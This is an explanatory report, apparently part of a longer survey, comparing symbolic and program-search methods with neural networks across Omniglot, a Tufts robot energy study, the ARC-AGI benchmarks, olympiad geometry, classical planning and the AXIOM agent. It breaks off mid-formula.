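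Learning curves often cross on real data. Viering and Loog describe a comparison in which the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and a simpler probabilistic method crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Other datasets may have been too small to reach the crossing point. Viering and Loog therefore recommend that benchmarks test several sample sizes and that researchers retune each method at every size, because the best settings change with the amount of data.

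The error of deep networks can fall slowly as data grows. Viering and Loog review one large study that estimated b at between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the field. Halving the error above the floor takes four times as much data when b is one half, as in the example, but about seven times as much at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Viering and Loog caution that such studies rarely test other formulas, so the power law is only a good candidate. One reason for the slow decline, according to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), is that a learner gradually works through a long tail of rare situations. The paper adds that other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so the curve alone does not identify the cause.

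Pretraining changes the comparison because it gives a flexible method useful assumptions before the method is fitted to the new data. If pretraining reduced the 3 in the flexible method's formula to 0.4, that method would be ahead at every sample size. Something similar has happened with tabular data, where foundation models have their largest advantage on small tables.

### Bayesian Program Learning

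*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) is the best-known demonstration that built-in structure can replace data. It presented Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Twenty people drew each character, and the dataset includes the path of the pen as well as the finished image. The paper also presented Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents each character as a short program for drawing it.

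A BPL program specifies the number of strokes and builds each stroke from a library of small pen movements. It also specifies whether each stroke begins independently of earlier strokes, at the start or end of one, or somewhere along one. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke and a vertical stroke that begins halfway along it.

Running the program produces one drawing of the character. Each run adds small random errors to the movements and starting points, slightly shifts and rescales the whole figure, and turns the pen's path into pixels. This gives a probability for any combination of program, drawing and image:

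P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) × P(drawing, given the program) × P(image, given the drawing)

BPL learns these probabilities from 964 background characters in 30 alphabets. The recorded pen paths show which movements are common, which tend to follow one another, how many strokes a character usually has, and how much people differ in drawing the same character.

To learn a new character from a single image, an inference algorithm proposes many ways a pen could have drawn the lines, adjusts the most promising ones to fit the image more closely, and keeps the five best programs. A good program must describe a plausible way of writing and reproduce the image.

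To judge whether a second image shows the same character, the algorithm refits the programs to it and calculates the probability of the second image given the first. This probability is high if ordinary variation in handwriting could turn one drawing into the other.

The main test was one-shot classification, which means recognising a category after seeing one example. Each question showed an image of an unfamiliar character and asked for its match among 20 characters from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. The error rate was 3.3 per cent for BPL, 4.5 per cent for people, 8.0 per cent for a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images match, and 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network. People could probably have done better, because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

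Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see which ones mattered. The error rose to 14.0 per cent when BPL could not build a character from several strokes, and to 11.0 per cent when it lacked some of the knowledge gained from the background alphabets. The structure mattered even more when background data were scarce. With only five background alphabets, BPL's error was 4.3 per cent for one selection and 4.0 per cent for another, while the convolutional network's was 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

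BPL could also copy a new character after seeing it. Judges shown nine human copies beside nine by BPL identified BPL's set only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. This rose to 59 per cent when they watched films of the strokes being drawn. BPL also invented new letters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, and judges could not tell these from letters invented by people.

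BPL learned each new character from one example, but only after training on 964 characters with 20 drawings each, or 19,280 drawings. It also trained on pen paths, while the networks trained only on images, so part of its lead may come from better data rather than from the use of programs.

### How the networks caught up

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a review of later work by BPL's inventors, found that many groups had adopted the dataset but made the test easier. They drew the 20 choices from different alphabets, so the characters looked less alike, and quadrupled the number of background characters by treating each rotated copy as a new one. A prototypical network, which turns images into lists of numbers and picks the nearest example, had an error rate of 4.0 per cent on the easier test and 13.7 per cent on the original. The lowest error rate for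 a neural or brain-inspired system on the original test was 7.3 per cent, from Vicarious's Recursive Cortical Network.

The original challenge was to perform five tasks with one model, including drawing new examples, dividing a character into strokes and inventing new characters. As of 2019, no new system had attempted all five.

Neural networks caught up on classification two years later. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) introduced AttentiveMatcher, a network that compares the parts of one image with the parts of another. The table shows percentage error rates on the original test.

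| Method | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets and rotated copies | 30 alphabets and rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 4.2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 23.2 | 13.5 | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.1 | 13.7 | – | 6.0 |
| AttentiveMatcher | 21.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Going from five alphabets to 30 improves BPL only slightly, as expected of a method with a strong bias, while the networks improve much more. With 30 alphabets, AttentiveMatcher does at least as well as BPL. Its error rate is 2.5 per cent against BPL's 3.3 per cent, but the test has only 400 questions, so the difference is 10 mistakes against 13 and could easily be chance. With five alphabets and no rotated copies, BPL is far ahead. Adding rotated copies closes most of that gap, but it also adds human knowledge, since a person decided that a rotated character makes a useful new one.

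Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but the program achieved it by using the fact that the 20 test images in each round all showed different characters. This let it correct some mistakes by elimination, which neither BPL nor the human participants did.

Progress on the other tasks has come partly from hybrids. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept BPL's idea of a drawing program but used neural networks to choose each stroke. Their single model handled four of the five tasks. They explain that BPL assumes a character's strokes are largely independent, which is untrue of real writing, so the characters it invents from scratch can look too simple. This is an example of a wrong assumption creating an error floor. *Character Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization* (2022) describes a drawing agent that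 learns, without recorded pen paths, to perform all the generation tasks and to divide characters into strokes.

*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) advocates non-neural methods but calls deep learning "close to optimal" on the classification task. It proposes a stricter challenge in which a system starts with no background data, which would exclude BPL too.

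General-purpose models that accept images have had trouble with Omniglot characters in a different task. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of images and asked whether the second could be a rotated version of the first. GPT-5.2 was right 75.6 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9, where guessing would give 50. The models did far better on photographs of familiar objects. Stronger models have since replaced both, and judging rotations differs from recognising a new character, so the result does not show that BPL would beat current models on its own test. But it suggests that extensive pretraining had not given these models a general ability to judge shape.

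BPL is efficient because its designers built in knowledge of one subject, how people draw characters with pen strokes. The same program cannot recognise a dog, and it leaves out some knowledge that people use even for characters, such as symmetry or the optional bar across a 7.

### What a full account of cost includes

A company choosing between two methods should count all the resources that each one uses, which a short formula can summarise:

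cost per use = (training + tuning + human labour + share of pretraining) / number of uses + running cost

Tuning can take many times more computation than the final training run if a team tries fifty settings. Pretraining takes a lot of computation, but many projects can share it, so each should count only a fraction of it. Human labour includes preparing features, labelling data and writing rules, and it is easy to overlook because measurements of electricity use don't include it. Claims of sample efficiency, such as those for the game-playing agent AXIOM, usually omit it too.

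Headlines often report only one of these terms. Live Science reported Pathway's claim that its BDH-CQ model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. That figure excludes the cost of training BDH-CQ and doesn't account for the many other things the OpenAI model can do.

### The Tufts robot comparison

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compares a neuro-symbolic robot controller with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to the university's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the neuro-symbolic approach could use "100 times less energy" than current systems.

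A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by moving a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. The three tests were a single move, a three-block tower (seven moves) and a four-block tower (15 moves), which appeared in neither side's training data.

The neural model in the comparison was π0, a pretrained model with freely available weights. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it, continuing their training on examples of the task. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received a correct instruction for each step from an outside planner.

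In the neuro-symbolic controller, a conventional planning program finds the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry them out. Another neural network locates the blocks in the camera images, and boosted trees estimate their positions. The controller is therefore an alternative to deep learning only in how it chooses moves.

| | Neuro-symbolic controller | π0, one command | π0, step-by-step instructions |
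|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, success | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, success | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours 26 minutes | 39 hours 42 minutes |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The neuro-symbolic controller won every test, but symbolic planning explains only part of the gap. If π0 completes each move with probability 0.87, independently of the others, it will complete seven in a row about 38 per cent of the time, against a measured 34 per cent. The same calculation for the neuro-symbolic controller gives 93 per cent, against a measured 95. Most of the difference on three blocks could therefore come from more reliable grasping. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, not to a wrong order of moves. The version of π0 given perfect instructions did worse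 than the version without them, so a plan alone was not enough.

The four-block test is better evidence for explicit planning. Both versions of π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game, while the planner worked out a new sequence. Some language models can also plan. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84 per cent of trials and an invalid one in the rest, but two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Conventional planners have been able to solve puzzles of this size for decades.

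The energy ratio depends on how energy use is counted. The table uses the version of π0 with one command, and the last four rows are for the three-block puzzle.

| What the count includes | π0 | Neuro-symbolic controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, graphics chip only | 61.7 MJ | 0.65 MJ | 95 |
| Training, graphics chip and main processor | 68.5 MJ | 0.85 MJ | 81 |
| One attempt | 7.96 kJ | 0.83 kJ | 10 |
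| One solved puzzle (energy per attempt / success rate) | 23.4 kJ | 0.87 kJ | 27 |
| Training and 1,000 attempts | 76.5 MJ | 1.7 MJ | 46 |
| Training and 100,000 attempts | 864 MJ | 84 MJ | 10 |

So the figure of 100 is roughly right for training alone. The university also states that the controller needs only 5 per cent of the energy to run, but the measurements in the paper give about 8 per cent for a single move and 10 per cent for the three-block puzzle. On four blocks, π0 used only 4 times as much energy as the controller, because the researchers stopped it early when it made no progress.

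These figures exclude the energy used to pretrain π0. As an illustration, if pretraining took 10,000 times as much energy as one fine-tuning run and 1,000 projects shared it, it would add 685 MJ to each project and raise the training ratio from 81 to almost 900. If a million projects shared it, the ratio would stay close to 81.

The comparison also leaves out tuning. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with its default settings, including a conversion step meant for a different kind of movement data. Switching this step off did not change the overall pattern, but they did not search for better settings. More tuning could have raised π0's success rate, and each additional setting tried would have used about another 65 MJ.

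The controller saves little money on training energy. Training π0 used 68.5 MJ, or about 19 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly three dollars at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The practical gains are that the controller trains in half an hour instead of almost two days, and that it runs without a graphics chip and draws about 19 watts instead of 115. The lower power draw matters for a robot that runs on a battery.

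### What each side knew

Both systems received the same camera images and the same readings of the arm's position. π0 also had its pretraining and 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. The neuro-symbolic controller had 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, and none of complete games.

However, its data also included a map of which arrangements of blocks can lead to which others. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the underlying method uses such a map. A person labels each demonstrated skill and marks which pictures show the same arrangement. A logical solver then looks for the simplest set of rules that reproduces the map. Nobody writes the rules of the puzzle by hand, but the map already separates possible moves from forbidden ones, and the method assumes that the map is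 complete and free of errors.

The designers also built in assumptions about movement. Each small network receives only the positions of the relevant block and its destination, relative to the gripper. The network therefore does not have to learn that the other blocks are irrelevant or that a grasp works the same way on the left and the right of the table. This strong inductive bias probably explains much of the reliability on single moves and the small number of demonstrations needed.

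The approach should work for other tasks with clear steps and rules. Lorang and colleagues also used it for kitchen tasks, assembly and a simulated forklift, and Duggan and colleagues suggest industrial assembly as an application. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that small neural models with a symbolic planner had a similar advantage over larger models that choose actions directly. In that study, people supplied the planning rules.

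The gains on shared robot benchmarks are useful but much smaller than the gap between 95 and 34 per cent on the puzzle. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a symbolic plan to a neural vision-language-action model, and its success rate on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, rose from 71.2 to 76.5 per cent. The rate rose from 45.4 to 51.8 per cent on a harder variant and from 40 to 60 per cent on a real robot.

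Unstructured tasks are a harder case. A crumpled shirt can lie in endlessly many positions, and nobody can map them all or say exactly when one ends and the next begins. The Tufts comparison did not include any tasks of this kind, which general models such as π0 are meant to handle.

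## Can search over programs and rules outperform neural networks at reasoning?

For about four years, search over programs did better than neural networks on the best-known test of abstract reasoning, but language models now lead by a wide margin. In olympiad geometry, search without a neural network is still competitive on problems that its formal language can express. In a 2025 comparison, classical planners, like the one that chose the moves in the Tufts robot study, matched the strongest language model. They also offer guarantees that language models do not.

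### How program search works

A program search usually tries combinations of small operations from a fixed library. Suppose a puzzle uses two-by-two grids. In the first example, a red cell at the top left becomes a blue cell at the top right. In the second, a red cell at the top right becomes a blue cell at the top left. The task is to work out the output for a test grid with a red cell at the bottom left.

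The library might contain four operations: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, turn it a quarter clockwise, and change red to blue. No single operation both moves and recolours the cell, so the search moves on to the 4 × 4 = 16 two-step programs. Four of them fit the first example. They use either the left-right mirror or the quarter turn, with the recolouring before or after it. The second example rules out the quarter turn, which would put the cell at the bottom right. The two remaining programs always give the same result, so the answer is a blue cell at the bottom right.

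The check against the examples is exact, and a person can read the program that passes it. The difficulty is the number of candidates:

programs with n steps = (operations in the library)ⁿ

A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 programs with two steps, 100 million with four and a trillion with six. A computer that checks a million programs a second needs 100 seconds for four steps, about 12 days for six and about 300 years for eight.

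Designers can reduce the work by trying short programs first, keeping only one of any group of programs that produce the same grids, and using a neural network to guess the next operation. If the network gives each correct step of a four-step program a probability of one half, sampling from it finds the program once in 16 attempts on average, instead of once in 100 million.

People write the library, so it contains much of the knowledge, as the pen strokes did in Bayesian Program Learning. If a puzzle needs an operation that the library lacks and that no combination of its other operations can replace, more computing time does not help.

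### The first ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to resist memorisation. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples, drawn on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, so a system cannot look up the answer in its training data. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the hidden part of the test scored 97 and 98 per cent.

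The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later co-founded to run the tests, describes the contest's history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations, and most entrants used this approach for the next three years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released the same year as the contest, scored 0. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o had reached only 5 per cent by 2024, and that simple enumeration could have reached as much as 50 per cent.

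This was good evidence for program search, because the puzzles were hidden and hundreds of teams had competed. The comparison with GPT-3 was less fair, since OpenAI had not prepared that model for the test. Deep learning took the lead in the contest in 2024 with a new technique, test-time training, which reached 53.5 per cent. It continues to train a network on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers.

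In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did much better. It was a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. On 100 hidden puzzles it scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The first run cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so it was not new to the format.

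OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. ARC Prize speculated that it was performing a kind of program search, in which the network guided the search and each candidate program was a chain of instructions in ordinary language. If so, o3 lacked one strength of the older method, which searches over programs in code that a computer can check by running them on the examples. A computer cannot run instructions in English, so another model has to judge them.

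### Cheap search and expensive models

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People need about 300 seconds to solve each one, compared with 30 in the first version. Case and Danger note that its designers also removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. This made it a better test of reasoning but a worse way to compare program search with networks, because it excluded puzzles that suited simple search.

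The 2025 contest limited computing power and barred internet access. NVIDIA's team won with 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, using a four-billion-parameter network and many artificial puzzles. Outside the contest, ARC Prize (2025) recorded 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle for a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

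Program search without a neural network is still competitive when the budget is small. Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, evolves a population of programs and prefers those that describe the examples most briefly. It solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, or 13.33 per cent. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at a higher cost than AlexNot. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the NVIDIA team's network and reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

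That advantage has since shrunk. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the 2026 leaderboard. The network probably cost far more per puzzle than AlexNot, but it solved more than twice the share of puzzles.

The 2026 contest ended with four teams above 85 per cent on the hidden puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one strong entry, in which several copies of a freely available language model separately write and test programs, and a further step inspects the results and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. It still searches over programs and checks them exactly, but a neural network writes the candidates and nobody has to supply a library.

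High scores on the first two tests may overstate how well models handle new problems. When the foundation checked Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, such as 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A company can also generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that little in the hidden puzzles is new to it.

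### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, which opened in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible actions and receives no instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. The hidden games use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the system needed)²

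A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 per cent for that level, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than a person. The total therefore depends on efficiency as well as on how many levels the system completes. A system that finished every level but always needed 26 per cent more actions than a person would score about 63 per cent.

At launch, the best of the four leading models scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why two later models also stayed below 1 per cent. The models often noticed what one action did but could not work out a general rule of the game from it. They also mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted actions on the wrong theory.

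Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent in another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, a "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long histories.

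An adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do in ordinary use, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness made the company's model forget what it had worked out. Chollet accepted general settings open to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 without, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2.

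By 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100 per cent on the three tests. The table shows how scores and costs changed.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search (contest winner) | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, six attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 a puzzle |
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 a puzzle |
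| 2025 | NVIDIA's contest network | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| 2026 | AlexNot (program search) | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | about $475 a game |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | about $342 a game |

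The last two costs are the totals of $26,098 and $18,817 divided by the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 to 25 times as much as a person. But with the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

### A neural network that writes symbols

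ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examined the notes that Astra kept during the games. Astra had developed a shorthand for objects, positions and rules. One plan, for a game with extending arms, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step gives the arm's colour. The notes are a small symbolic model of the game, written in a notation that no programmer had supplied.

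In a separate trial, the foundation let Astra write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, such as board readers, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is program search as the 2020 contestants understood it, except that the network wrote the operations during the game.

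Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He has a point about representation, because the strongest system on a test that requires new rules kept track of explicit objects and laws. But people did not have to build the symbolic part, since Astra learned to produce it through the kind of training that Marcus thought insufficient on its own.

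Astra's notes also do not prove that the notation caused the success. ARC Prize observed the notes but did not report a run in which Astra worked without them, and it could not see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserved. Evidence from weaker models is more direct. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything they had seen, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 rose from about 13 per cent on the public games to 95 with no change to its weights. The public games are easier than the hidden ones. The gain is also somewhat inflated because the team reran games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, but this selection can't explain most of the 82-point difference.

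Adding hand-built structure does not always help. Tufa Labs won an interim prize in mid-2026 with a small open model that played by writing Python. The team told ARC Prize (2026) that its hand-crafted tools had made the model worse and that letting the model improvise worked better.

Like Claude Code, Astra counts as deep learning because a neural network makes the decisions. The distinction between neural and symbolic methods still describes parts of a system, but it no longer separates the leading systems. A network is good at proposing candidate programs, and a computer can check them exactly by running them. The specific combination of blind enumeration and a fixed, human-written library has lost ground on ARC-AGI. Outsiders can read the solvers Astra writes, though not its weights, but reading the solvers does not explain why Astra chose them.

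### Olympiad geometry

Geometry suits symbolic methods better, because a small formal language can express many of its problems. In January 2024 Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a rule engine.

The engine applies rules such as "two lines parallel to a third are parallel to each other" until it can derive nothing new, and it solves equations about angles, lengths and ratios. It cannot add points or lines to the figure. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, a person might mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This line splits the triangle into two with the same three side lengths, so the equal angles follow. There are infinitely many possible additions, so a search cannot try them all. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes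 one addition, the engine derives everything it can, and these steps repeat until the system reaches the goal or runs out of time.

To train the model without human proofs, the team generated random figures, let the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the parts of the figure it needed. Where the proof needed a point that the statement of the fact did not mention, the model learned to propose that point. This produced about 100 million examples. AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for gold medallists. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written advice about which points to add. The strongest earlier method, Wu's, solved 10.

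Wen-Tsun Wu published his method in the late 1970s. It gives every point coordinates and turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B is at (2, 0), and P at (x, y) lies on the circle with diameter AB. The assumption is

(x − 1)² + y² − 1 = 0

The claim that the angle at P is a right angle becomes

x(x − 2) + y² = 0

Both left-hand sides expand to x² − 2x + y², so dividing the second polynomial by the first leaves a remainder of zero, which proves the theorem. Harder problems have many equations, and the method arranges them so that the program can divide by one after another.

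Shiven Sinha and colleagues reran this baseline a few months later and found that Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, not 10. Combined with the rule engine, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with five minutes per problem and no neural network. It solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

| Method | Neural network | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
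| AlphaGeometry's rule engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun by Sinha and colleagues | No | 15 |
| Rule engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |

With the corrected baseline, AlphaGeometry's lead could easily be chance. It solved six problems that the symbolic combination missed, and missed two that the combination solved. Both of those came from Wu's method, since AlphaGeometry already includes the rule engine. A split of 6 to 2 gives p = 0.29 on a sign test, whereas the original 25 against 10 looked decisive. The weak baseline had favoured the neural method, as weak baselines did in fluid dynamics and recommender systems.

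Wu's method gives a yes-or-no answer and pages of algebra, but not a proof that people can easily read. In its basic form, it handles equations but not statements about order, such as that one point lies between two others.

Later systems improved both with and without neural networks. AlphaGeometry 2, with a stronger language model and a much faster engine, solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, against 27 for the first version. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, another hybrid, solved 43. In late 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues removed the network again, used hand-written rules of thumb to choose the extra points, and solved 28 of the original 30 problems on ordinary processors. Those problems had been public for almost two years, so the designers could have fitted their rules to them, but the result shows that the language model was not necessary.

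In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, including the one on geometry. They wrote their proofs in English and used no geometry engine. The symbolic programs cost much less to run on problems they can express, and no human has to grade their results, but the general models can also attempt number theory and combinatorics.

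### Planning

A classical planner needs a formal description of the problem, usually in a notation called PDDL. It lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and the available actions, each with its conditions and effects. For example, in a world of toy blocks, moving block A from block B to the table requires that nothing is on A. Afterwards, A is on the table and nothing is on B.

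The planner searches through the situations that such actions can reach. Five blocks allow 501 arrangements and ten allow about 59 million, so the planner needs guidance. A program roughly estimates how far each situation is from the goal, for instance by ignoring anything that actions undo, and the planner explores the most promising situations first.

This design gives four guarantees, provided that the description is correct. Every plan that the planner returns will work, because it applied each action's conditions and effects along the way. If a plan exists, a complete search will find it, given enough time and memory. If none exists, the search can prove this by exhausting the possibilities. Some planners also guarantee the shortest plan. They rank each situation by

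steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

and if the estimate is never too high, the first plan that they complete in this order is a shortest one.

A language model writes a plan one word at a time and offers none of these guarantees. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on block puzzles. It solved 97.8 per cent of the standard ones, while the planner Fast Downward solved all of them, each in a fraction of a second. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and facts with unrelated words, which makes no difference to a planner, o1-preview solved only 52.8 per cent. Given puzzles with no solution, it recognised 27 per cent as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54 per cent.

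Language models then improved quickly. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave three newer models 360 tasks from a planning competition and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a well-known planner from about 2011, solved 204. After the researchers scrambled the names in the tasks, GPT-5 solved 152 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 146, while LAMA's result did not depend on the names. GPT-5 therefore still relied partly on the meaning of words, although much less than the 2024 model had. LAMA is a general baseline and more specialised planners exist, so roughly matching it does not make GPT-5 equal to the best planners.

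All these models are now more than a year old. The ARC Prize replays are newer evidence that language models can plan. A classical planner cannot work in that setting without help, because the player is given neither the rules nor a PDDL file. Astra first had to discover what the actions did, and then, given a code interpreter, it wrote its own planners.

Combining the two approaches can keep the guarantees. In another 2025 study, Corrêa and colleagues asked language models to write estimating functions for each type of task as short Python programs, then used the best one in an ordinary planner. The planner solved more new tasks with these functions than with standard general-purpose estimates. A bad estimate can slow the planner but cannot make it produce an invalid plan.

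A combination that takes fewer resources is to have the language model propose a plan and a validator check it. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the Tufts study, GPT-5 gave a valid plan 84 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would be valid 99.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.16³), and the validator would reject the invalid ones. But three failures would not show that the puzzle has no solution, and a valid plan might not be the shortest. The formal description of the problem can also be wrong. If a language model mistranslates an English request into PDDL, a planner will solve the mistranslated problem.

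## Has an agent without neural networks outperformed deep reinforcement learning?

AXIOM, an agent that learns to play video games without a neural network, has outperformed deep reinforcement learning on some simple games. The company VERSES AI presented it in May 2025. In 10,000 steps of play, it scored far more points than two strong neural agents on four of ten games, but fewer than both on two. VERSES also designed the games, and AXIOM's built-in assumptions match the rules the company followed in making them, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

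Unlike a classical planner, a learning agent has to discover the rules of its task by acting. The usual way to build such an agent is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, such as points in a game. These agents often need far more practice than a person does, and AXIOM's developers wanted an agent that needs less.

### Active inference

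AXIOM follows active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, VERSES's chief scientist. An active-inference agent adjusts its beliefs until its probabilistic model explains what it has seen, and uses the model to predict the results of possible actions.

Learning consists of reducing a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise of the observations:

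free energy ≥ −log(probability of the observations under the model)

Calculating that probability exactly would mean adding up every possible explanation of the observations, which usually takes too long. Free energy is easier to calculate, and keeping it low also keeps the surprise low.

To choose an action, the agent compares plans by the reward it expects and by how much it expects to learn. AXIOM scores a plan as

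value = sum over future steps t of 0.99ᵗ × (expected reward + 0.1 × expected information gain)

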